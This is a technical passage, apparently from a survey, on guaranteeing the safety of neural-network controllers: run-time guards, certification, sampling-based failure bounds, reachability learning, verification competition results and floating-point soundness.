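If a guard corrects all dangerous actions during training, the network may never learn to avoid them. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 networks on a pendulum task and two spacecraft docking tasks. In the docking tasks, the guard enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres from the target to 0.2 m/s at docking. After training, they tested each network 100 times, both with and without the guard.

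The table shows the average success rates for networks trained with a common learning algorithm, PPO, and a Simplex guard that simulates its backup. In training, some networks lost a small amount of reward each time the guard intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
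| Docking in two dimensions | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Dependence on the guard was strongest in two-dimensional docking, where the penalty only partly removed it and success with the guard also fell. In three-dimensional docking, the penalised networks did well with or without the guard. Whether a network became dependent also varied with the random seed used in training, so a developer can rule this out only by testing each network.

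Across all the experiments, the networks that performed best without a guard had mostly been trained without one, with a penalty for breaking safety rules. This is an option only where violations during training do no harm, as in a simulator. Among the guards, a Simplex guard with a precomputed safe set worked best. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this is because Simplex intervenes only at the last moment, so the network is trained on more of the consequences of its own actions.

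One reply is that a network's dependence on its guard does no harm if the guard is always on. *Learning When to Act* (2026) treats the guard as a permanent part of the design for a network that chooses both a command and how long to hold it. With the guard, the network could hold commands for longer, which saves communication. Without it, networks needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per trial and earned much lower rewards.

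But the guard may then control the system most of the time. In one test on the pendulum, the network could choose the command but not how long to hold it, and the guard intervened on 80.6% of steps. The result was in effect a conventional linear controller. A network that depends on its guard also leaves little protection if the guard fails. Hobbs and colleagues write that a guard should add to confidence in the main controller and not replace it.

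### Other objections

Critics also say that guards are too cautious. Suppose a spring with friction has to keep its position and velocity between −1 and 1, and the guard's backup supplies the spring's usual force. Hobbs and colleagues give a safe set for this system based on a Lyapunov function:

1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² ≤ 1.

This ellipse covers only about 69% of the allowed square. A guard that relied on it alone would reject the state x₁ = 0.95, x₂ = 0. A guard that simulates the backup would accept this state, because the trajectory stays in the square and soon enters the ellipse.

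Unnecessary interventions were a serious concern for Auto GCAS, whose requirements rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that a recovery counts as justified only if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

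In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control once it takes over, so one bad command can shut the network out permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network after a takeover and retrains it while the system runs, so that it issues fewer unsafe commands. The case studies include a rover crossing a field of obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

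Guards can also cause deadlock, where the system stays safe but never finishes its task. Suppose a robot drives straight at the centre of a round pillar, with its goal directly behind the pillar. A control barrier function filter slows the robot to a stop in front of the pillar, and the robot stays there as long as the network outputs the same direction. If the robot had approached slightly off-centre, the same filter would have let it slide around the side. The guard is meant to guarantee only "always not U", leaving the network or a route planner to get the robot to its goal. That is reasonable for a delivery robot, which can stop safely, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup controller needs somewhere safe to send it.

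Several guards on one machine can conflict. One guard might make an aircraft climb to avoid the ground while another is meant to keep it out of restricted airspace. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, and may cross the airspace boundary to avoid a crash. A combined guard could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses a related problem. When engineers derive switching rules for a large system all at once, the number of states grows too quickly, so the paper derives a rule for each component separately, from stated assumptions about the others.

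The most serious worry is that if the guard is wrong, nothing else stops the network. Supporters answer that the guard can be simple enough to verify thoroughly, with short switching logic and manoeuvres planned in advance. Engineers can also monitor its inputs for missing or implausible data. Auto GCAS does not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, but this leaves the aircraft without a guard.

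Monitoring of this kind may miss an error that looks plausible. If a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images and the guard uses that estimate, a single error can make both the controller and the guard act on a wrong position. The guard therefore needs an independent source of information about the state, or a proven bound on the estimate's error.

### Guards and aviation approval

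Aviation certification methods were developed for conventional software and do not answer some of the technical questions that machine learning raises. Before approval, engineers have to trace every function of a program to a written requirement and show by testing that it meets that requirement, including when sensors fail. A network's behaviour comes from training data, so there is often no line of code to trace. It is also unclear how much of the evidence still applies after the network is retrained.

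According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are adapting their existing principles to learned software and still developing guidance. Their work covers model validation, data quality, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. The magazine expects manufacturers to seek approval first for narrow functions they can verify thoroughly.

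A guard fits the existing process better than a network does, because it can be conventional software with written requirements and it stays the same when engineers retrain the network. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard for this approach. It covered unmanned aircraft and followed the Simplex design, with monitors and one or more recovery functions around a complex controller. The 2021 edition applies to aircraft systems more generally and allows other kinds of filter.

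Hobbs and colleagues see this as a near-term route to certification for controllers that engineers cannot verify by other means. But ASTM does not approve aircraft, so a manufacturer that follows F3269 still has to convince the aviation authority that its guard is adequate.

The numerical target is also demanding. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours. If a network issued a fatal command once in 1,000 flight hours, the guard could miss no more than one in a million of them. If the network issued one every million hours, the guard could miss one in a thousand, which is much easier to demonstrate.

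## Accepting a probability of failure in place of a proof

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is a probability. Some researchers think that learned controllers should be held to the same kind of claim, because a worst-case proof is out of reach for many of them. The network may be too large, or the plant may have too many variables. Engineers can still run such a system many times and put an upper bound on its failure rate, with a stated level of confidence. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) compares the two approaches by coverage. A formal method may cover a large volume of scenarios at once but can be tedious to fit to a particular controller, while sampling is easy to set up but covers only scattered points.

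### What a series of safe runs shows

Suppose each run of a system fails with an unknown probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs all end safely is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 − 0.05^(1/n) or more, this chance would be at most 5%. After n safe runs, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent test runs are all safe, the probability of failure is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, where 3 is −ln 0.05 (about 2.996) rounded up. For 1,000 safe runs, the bound is 0.3%. "95% confidence" means that engineers who follow this procedure will make a false statement at most 5% of the time.

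The bound does not depend on the number of state variables, the size of the network or the form of the equations. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many runs, but each tenfold reduction in the failure probability takes ten times as many. Claiming a failure probability of at most one in a billion with 95% confidence requires three billion runs without a failure. If each run simulates one flight hour, that is about 340,000 years of flight. A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would need four months, and they would have to start again after every change to the controller.

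A run-time guard makes the target easier to test. In the earlier example, the network issues one fatal command in a million hours and the guard misses one in a thousand of them. Three million hours without a fatal command would support the first figure, and 3,000 successful interventions would support the second. But a network this reliable would issue so few fatal commands during the test that engineers would have to construct most of the 3,000 themselves, and the guard might handle those more easily than real ones.

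### Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction

Engineers can also use random tests to choose a safety margin. Suppose they simulate 999 emergency stops on random roads and use the longest stopping distance as the car's assumed stopping distance. By the same calculation, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of future stops will be longer.

This is a simple case of scenario optimisation, which finds the best design that satisfies one constraint for each sampled scenario. The standard theorem assumes that the samples are independent and that the constraints are convex in the design parameters, and it requires more samples when the design has more parameters.

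One freak result can make the margin needlessly large. Engineers may discard the k worst samples if they accept a weaker bound ε on the failure probability. With confidence 1 − β, the bound holds if

Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing at most k failures in n runs when the true failure probability is ε. With k = 0 this is the basic bound. If the engineers discard the nine longest stops and use the tenth, the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.6%.

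Conformal prediction assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence. Under it, the next stop is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 stops by length, so the chance that it is longer than the tenth longest of the first 999 is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 stops that the engineers might have drawn. For the set they did draw, the bound with 95% confidence is again 1.6%. Lin and Bansal (2023) prove in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* that this agreement is general, because the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation.

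Conformal prediction can also put an error margin around a forecast. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts another vehicle's steering and acceleration, uses a physical model to calculate its path, and then applies conformal prediction to quantify the uncertainty of that path.

### Learned value functions corrected by sampling

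Sampling can also correct a learned version of the Hamilton-Jacobi value function V, which is positive where some control strategy can keep the system safe. Computing V on a grid is practical only up to about five variables. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V.

DeepReach trains without examples of correct values. Its loss measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at random states and how far it is from the known value at the final time. Training starts at the final time and gradually moves to earlier ones. The network uses sine activations because the safe controller depends on the gradient of V, which ReLU networks represented poorly in the tests.

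| Problem | State variables | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, one trying to hit the other, in relative coordinates | 3 | 16 |
| The same two vehicles in separate coordinates | 6 | 17 |
| Three vehicles, one trying to cause a collision | 9 | 20 |
| Two cars passing a stranded car on a narrow road | 10 | 25 |

With three variables, the learned unsafe set differed from a grid solution by 0.43% in volume. The nine-variable problem has no grid solution to compare with. In that problem, DeepReach found states from which the pursuer can force the other two vehicles to collide with each other. Analyzing each pair of vehicles separately misses these states.

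*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) went further and reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. However, *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes DeepReach as data-inefficient, particularly for high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics and constraints.

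Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network will make errors, which makes a guarantee difficult. *ConDR* (2026) explains that the direction of the error matters. A learned value that is too low makes safe states appear unsafe, which only makes the system more cautious, but one that is too high can make unsafe states appear safe. In the earlier example of a car driving towards a wall, where V = p − v²/10, a car travelling at 20 m/s from 39 metres away has a V of −1, so it may crash even under full braking. A network that overestimates V by 2 would return +1 and classify this state as safe.

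Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct such errors by simulation. Their program draws random states that the network classifies as safe and runs the learned controller from each. If any run fails, the program finds the highest learned value among the failed states and from then on accepts only states with higher values. It then draws a new sample, and it stops when every run in a round is safe. Their theorem asks for at least

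(2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

runs per round, which is 75,683 for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. With a network that they had deliberately undertrained, the program needed four rounds.

A large error in one region can make this correction excessive everywhere else. If the car's network overestimates V by 2 only at speeds near 20 m/s, the correction still adds 2 metres to the required distance at every speed. Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore allow some failures and use the formula with k. On a problem with three cars and nine variables, lowering the guaranteed safe fraction from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the accepted region from 56% to 81% of the state space. In one sample of 3,684,118 runs, they counted 731 failures, which gives a safe fraction of at least 99.979% with 90% confidence.

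They also retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs. For a rocket that has to land while avoiding no-go zones, no region of the state space met a 99.99% requirement under the original network. After retraining, a region covering 19% of the state space did.

The simulated plants in both papers have no disturbances. DeepReach can include a worst-case disturbance when it learns V, but the sampled guarantee does not cover disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave this to future work. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) address the loss of usable states by computing a cautious safe set in advance with scenario optimisation, then refining it around the current state during operation. In drone-racing simulations, this helped drones reach their goals safely more often.

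### Proofs about random systems

If the distribution of the noise is known, engineers can prove a bound on the failure probability without relying on sampled runs. They look for a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set U, and satisfies

E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x) for every x outside U,

where the left side is the expected value of B at the next step. The values of B along a trajectory, up to the moment it enters U, then form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never above its current one. The probability that the system ever enters U from a state x₀ is at most B(x₀).

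If we freeze the system when it enters U, the expected value of B still never rises, so it is at most B(x₀) at every later time. B is at least 1 in every frozen run and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is at least the probability that the system has entered U. That probability is therefore at most B(x₀).

For example, suppose a drone hovers d metres from a wall. Each second, a gust pushes it 1 metre closer with probability 1/3, and otherwise its controller moves it 1 metre away. Let B = 2^(−d), which is 1 at the wall. Its expected next value is

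(1/3)·2^(−(d−1)) + (2/3)·2^(−(d+1)) = 2^(−d),

so the condition holds. If the drone starts 30 metres from the wall, the probability that it ever hits the wall is at most 2^(−30), just under one in a billion. Testing would take three billion runs to support a similar figure, and only for the length of time that each run lasted.

The proof depends on the noise model. If the probability of a gust is 0.4 instead of 1/3, this B no longer satisfies the condition, and the probability of a collision is about 5 in a million, more than 5,000 times as high.

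*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) uses a bound of this kind for learned controllers. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous time, with a neural network as B. It trains B on samples, then verifies the condition by interval bound propagation. Its examples include a randomly disturbed pendulum with a neural controller. *Formal Verification of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Zhi, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes barrier certificates as giving either qualitative or quantitative guarantees.

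### Searching for a failure

Falsification is a directed search for a run that breaks the requirement. Most tools use a number called robustness, which measures how far a run is from a violation. If a car's speed must stay below 120, the robustness is the smallest value of 120 minus the speed during the run, and a negative value means the run broke the limit. The tool simulates the system on one input, calculates the robustness of the resulting run, and tries to find another input that gives a lower value.

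*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools on shared problems, with ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. In one problem, the tool controls the throttle and brake of a car with an automatic gearbox and must bring its speed to 120 within 20 seconds. The table shows results for inputs that stay constant over fixed intervals.

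| Search method | Successful trials out of 10 | Mean simulations in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 | none |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | none |
| ATheNA | 0 | none |
| ConBO-LS | 5 | 1,132 |
| ForeSee | 8 | 473 |
| CRLFal | 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 1 |

Random testing found no violation in 15,000 simulations. By the basic bound, fewer than 0.02% of random inputs break the limit, with 95% confidence. Yet GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 to propose inputs, broke the limit on the first attempt in every trial. GPT-5 presumably proposed full throttle without braking, which a driver could easily do but a random sequence almost never contains.

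When a directed search finds nothing, the basic bound does not apply, because each input depends on earlier results. The failed search is stronger evidence of safety if the tool is good at finding failures in similar systems. In the competition, no method with results for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network found a violation. For a neural controller that positions a levitating magnet, even random testing found a violation in each of ten trials.

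Part-X was the only method that reported probabilities with its search results. It divides the inputs into regions and uses a statistical model to estimate the robustness in each. For a requirement on the spacing of five cars, it found no violation and gave a 95% upper limit of zero on the share of failing inputs, but CRLFal found violations of the same requirement in eight of ten trials. In a gear-change problem, Part-X found violations in all ten trials but still gave an upper limit of zero. Random testing needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail. These limits clearly cannot serve as guarantees, though Khandait and colleagues do not analyse them in depth.

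### When the distribution changes

The main weakness of sampling is that the bound applies only to the distribution the engineers sampled, and more runs do not fix this. A human adversary does not choose inputs at random, and a delivery robot tested in summer will meet different conditions in winter. The neural airship controller described earlier never crashed in its tests because random gusts rarely came in a dangerous order.

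The controller can also change the distribution of states. Lin and Bansal bound the share of unsafe states in a region. These states are likely to lie near the region's edge, where a small error can change the sign of V. If a run-time guard intervenes only at the edge, an aggressive network may keep bringing the system there. The system could then fail at a rate far above the share of unsafe states.

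Supporters of sampling reply that engineers can test under harsher conditions than they expect in service, or use distributionally robust bounds, which hold for every distribution close enough to the sampled one. If the failure probability in testing is at most p, and the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between testing and operation, then the failure probability in operation is at most p + ρ. With p = 0.3% and ρ = 1%, the bound is 1.3%. This is useful for moderate targets. But a claim of one failure in a billion would require ρ to be below one in a billion too, which engineers could hardly establish from data.

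Another version limits ratios instead of differences. If no event is more than c times as likely in operation as in testing, the failure probability in operation is at most cp. If icy roads made up 1% of the tests but make up 10% of winter driving, c must be at least 10, and a bound of 0.3% becomes 3% or more. If the tests included no icy roads, no value of c is large enough.

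## How large a system can be verified

A worst-case proof takes more effort for a larger system, unlike a bound from random runs, and the five approaches differ on how large a system such a proof can cover. The best measurements for whole closed loops come from the ARCH-COMP category for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in 2026. The networks, which Sasaki and colleagues call fairly simple, have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. They take at most 12 inputs and send at most 6 commands to the plant.

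### Results of the 2026 competition

A tool can prove a requirement, refute it by finding a run that breaks it, or reach no conclusion. The table shows times in seconds for most of the benchmarks. It omits immrax, which analyses each loop without the sample-and-hold. "No proof" means that a tool was inconclusive or has no result for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | State variables | Readings | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
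|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
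| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller initial set | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | refuted, 1.9 |

The quadrotor, with 12 state variables, is the largest plant that any tool verified. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and must bring the altitude into a narrow band and keep it there. Only the three position coordinates and three velocities are uncertain at the start, each ranging from −0.4 to 0.4, while the angles and rotation rates start at zero.

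JuliaReach could not verify the full quadrotor problem, but it succeeded in ten seconds when each of the six uncertain variables ranged only from −0.004 to 0.004. These ranges are 100 times narrower than the original ones, so covering the original set would take 10^12 sets of this size, or more than 300,000 years at ten seconds each.

The airplane also has 12 state variables, and its controller takes 12 inputs and outputs 6 commands. All three tools showed within seconds that the airplane violates its requirement. Showing a violation takes only one bad run, so the number of variables matters much less than in a proof. The result is therefore not evidence that tools can prove a controller of that size safe.

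No tool solved the docking benchmark, although its plant is linear and has only four variables. The spacecraft may move no faster than 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre between it and its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The initial set also leaves little room for error. At the closest starting position, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the spacecraft may be moving at 0.396 m/s, so overestimating its speed by 2% makes the proof fail. JuliaReach found a proof in about seven seconds when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowers the top starting speed to 0.198 m/s.

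CORA verified the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, only after its developers cut the initial range of each variable to 40% of its width. This left 2.6% of the initial set's volume. It would take 81 such pieces to cover the whole set, and about five hours to verify them all if the rest are no harder than this one.

The tools ran on the same 64-core server, so their times are comparable. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged all four tools' results repeatable. They also note that developers usually know the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them. The competition used secret benchmarks only in the category for linear dynamics. Anyone applying the tools to a new system with default settings should expect worse results.

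Recent progress on these benchmarks has been mostly in speed. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, and its proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had also found results similar to the previous year's, with slightly shorter times for two tools.

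The limit of a thousand neurons partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. The competition's organisers have not yet set problems with much larger controllers, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest adding some. The results therefore do not show that a controller with 10,000 neurons cannot be verified.

### What makes a proof expensive

Splitting the initial set reduces over-approximation, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of n variables produces 2^n pieces, which is 64 for six variables, 4,096 for 12 and over a million for 20. Halving every range again multiplies that number by 2^n.

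Tools limit this growth by splitting only some of the variables. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the three position coordinates into eight parts each and one velocity into two, which gave 1,024 pieces. Dividing all six uncertain variables into eight parts each would have given 262,144 pieces and, at the same rate, taken ten days instead of an hour.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a verification task for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The standard version of α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. A new version, which uses linear constraints to cut away parts of each subproblem, finished in 22 hours after examining 1.1 billion subproblems.

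Discrete choices multiply in the same way. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the pilot can respond to many of the advisories with any of three accelerations, so ten decisions allow up to 59,049 sequences. None of the tools analysed all of them. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed two fixed rules. Under the first, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and under the second, the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. JuliaReach analysed only the first. These proofs don't cover a pilot who varies the choice, because a different acceleration can lead to a different advisory.

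The number of readings matters because each one adds some over-approximation. Suppose each reading widens the computed set by 1% and the plant neither spreads trajectories apart nor draws them together. The set is then 1.6 times its true width after 50 readings and 145 times after 500. The cart-pole controller reads the state every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of this high frequency. Frequent readings can make the real loop behave better, as they did for the heated room, but they also make its proof longer.

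Network size predicts difficulty less well. The unicycle car's controller has 500 hidden neurons, and all three tools verified it within 11 seconds. The quadrotor's has only 192, yet CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour. The two navigation controllers are the same size, but CORA took about 180 times as long to verify one as the other.

### Networks checked without a plant

Programs that check a network alone, without the system it controls, can handle far larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks with up to 138 million parameters (weights and constants). The table compares some of them with two closed loops from ARCH-COMP, whose parameter counts are estimated from their layer sizes.

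| Problem | Parameters | Inputs that vary | What a proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | one pass, for small changes to one image |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | up to 5 | one pass, for a range of encounters |
| Neural safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | one pass, for the whole state space |
| Quadrotor in ARCH-COMP | 9,300 | 6 of 12 | 50 passes, with the plant moving in between |
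| Docking in ARCH-COMP | 68,000 | 4 | 40 passes, with the plant moving in between |

The parameter counts for VNN-COMP describe the networks in its benchmark problems, and a tool may not have solved the largest ones. Even so, VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the docking controller. Better software does not explain this gap, since α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP, also provides the network analysis for CROWN-Reach, and CORA entered both competitions.

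An image benchmark typically tests whether a tiny change to the pixels can alter the classification. Within such a small range of inputs, most of the network's units stay on or stay off, so a verifier has few cases to separate. A controller, however, has to work over a wide range of states, and any looseness in the bounds on its first command also loosens the bounds on the state at the second reading.

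The safety certificates in VNN-COMP show how a wide region limits network size even without repeated analysis. Each problem combines the plant, controller and certificate in one network, and the proof must hold throughout a bounded state space. These networks are tens of thousands of times smaller than VGGNet16. The type of network also matters. The α,β-CROWN developers kept the two vision transformers they contributed to about 70,000 parameters each because transformers are hard to verify.

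### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Engineers may be able to make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. The navigation benchmark tests this idea with a robot that has to avoid a square obstacle and be inside a goal region after six seconds. Its two controllers have the same layers, but the developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses individual states. They trained the other by representing uncertainty about the state as a set and using the whole set to update the weights.

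CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets. Switching to the controller trained on sets also cut CROWN-Reach's time from 135 to 22 seconds and the number of pieces from 640 to 25. JuliaReach could verify only the controller trained on sets. A likely explanation is that this controller gives similar commands in neighbouring states, so the reachable set spreads less and loose bounds matter less.

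This is good evidence that training can make a proof easier, but it comes from one pair of controllers and a plant with four variables, only two of which have uncertain initial values. CORA's team developed the training method, which uses zonotopes, and this may be why CORA gained the most. Sasaki and colleagues also do not compare how well the two controllers perform when both are safe.

Training networks to be verifiable may reduce their performance, judging by results from image classifiers. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained classifiers so that a verifier could prove them robust to small changes in pixel values. A network trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range classified 84% of test images correctly, compared with 57% for one trained for changes of up to 8/255. Even with this training, the verifier α,β-CROWN could not settle 5% of 60,000 tasks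 within 1,000 seconds each.

A robust controller can also be unsafe. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the tools showed that the controller labelled "more robust" violated its requirement, which allowed a narrower range of states than the other controller's.

### How the different approaches respond

Researchers who analyse the whole loop expect better bounds to reduce the need for splitting. The quadrotor results support this expectation, since CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach. On the double pendulum, however, CROWN-Reach produced a proof and CORA did not. Tighter bounds also take longer to compute. In one test by Akinwande and colleagues, bounds that made the reachable set 3.3 times smaller took seven times as long.

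Many tests of new bounds still use small systems. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), for example, uses a linear quadrotor model with six variables and a controller with 64 hidden neurons. A method that needed a thousandth as many pieces would be a large advance, but it would allow only about ten extra halvings, too few to halve the range of each of 12 variables once.

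Certificate proofs avoid long horizons because the condition on a certificate covers only a single step or a rate of change. Error would therefore not compound over the cart-pole's 500 readings. But the condition has to hold over a much wider region than a typical initial set, so splitting that region again takes a lot of computation. Apart from those for monotone systems, the learned certificates described earlier were for systems with at most nine state variables.

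A control envelope makes it possible to check the network without modeling the plant or the passage of time. Programs like those in VNN-COMP can then do most of the checking, though one collision-avoidance network with 270 units still took up to five and a half hours. The size of the plant still makes the envelope itself harder to prove. The envelopes described earlier depend on a few quantities, such as distance and speed, and one for a quadrotor with 12 interacting variables would be much harder to find.

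The guarantee from a run-time guard does not depend on the network's size. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments, guards enforced almost the same speed limit as the one in the unsolved docking benchmark. However, the guarantee is for a different system, in which the guard may overrule the network. The guard also needs a safe set for the plant, and computing one on a grid is practical only up to about five variables.

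### A test that could settle the question

The ARCH-COMP benchmarks differ in plant, network, horizon and requirement all at once, so they do not show how the computation required grows with any one of these. A more decisive experiment would start from the quadrotor and change one thing at a time. The organisers could make the initial values of six, then nine, then all 12 variables uncertain, and separately enlarge the controller from 200 neurons to 20,000. They would have to keep the exact problems secret until the tools ran.

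If verification time at least doubled with each added variable, whole-loop proofs would remain limited to small plants, and faster computers would help little. If it grew only as a low power of the number of variables, the main argument from scale for guards and envelopes would no longer hold. The initial sets would have to be wide enough for practical use, since a proof that must split normal operation into 10^12 pieces is of little value. Repeating the series with controllers trained on sets would show whether the gain in the navigation benchmark carries over to larger systems.

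## Whether the proof covers the software that runs

The competition's proof for the quadrotor covers a mathematical model of the control loop, in which the network computes with real numbers and each command takes effect at once. A real quadrotor runs a program that rounds its numbers and needs time to compute each command, so the proof may not apply to it. The verifier is also a program, and a mistake in it could make the proof invalid.

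### Rounding

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format for running networks, cannot represent 2^24 + 1, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0. Double precision has more digits and gives 1. The order of operations also changes the result. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the terms of a long sum in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

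Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a verifier's claim false. They trained image classifiers to resist small changes in the pixels and checked them with MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming. They then adjusted images until the verifier only just accepted them as robust, and searched within the permitted changes for a version that the running network classified differently. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of running the network, and found such a version in 82 of the 320 cases. They found one in 32 of the 64 cases that used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, and in 8 of the 64 that used ordinary matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor.

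CROWN, which over-approximates the network's output, was harder to exploit. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images from one dataset but for none of the borderline versions, so the over-approximation provided a safety margin. However, Jia and Rinard constructed a network in which rounding alone determines whether a crucial unit switches on. CROWN verified this network as robust, yet they found a counterexample for each of the five ways of running it. In 2021, Zombori and co-authors exploited numerical errors inside the mixed-integer solver that a verifier relies on.

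One remedy is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. When the computer cannot represent a bound exactly, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact real-number result. JuliaReach uses interval arithmetic in its plant analysis. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such an interval can miss the number that the deployed network computes. For example, a verifier that computes (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 in double precision gets the interval [1, 1]. If the deployed program adds the same numbers as (2^53 + 1) − 2^53, it gets 0, which is outside that interval. A verifier that used the second order would get [0, 2], which contains both results.

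Szász and colleagues also built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when the arithmetic runs in a particular order or precision. None of the verifiers they tested detected it. This matters most to a buyer who verifies a network before using it.

For a controller that engineers train themselves, rounding is a smaller problem. A standard bound from numerical analysis limits the error in a single-precision weighted sum of 64 inputs to about 0.000004 times the sum of the absolute values of its terms, whatever the order of addition. Engineers can carry this error through the layers and treat the result as an extra disturbance on the command. The certificate for the controlled spring, for example, remained valid for command errors of up to almost 0.5, far more than rounding would cause in a small network. A learned certificate is more vulnerable to rounding if training stopped as soon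 as the loss reached zero, because it may have no margin for error.

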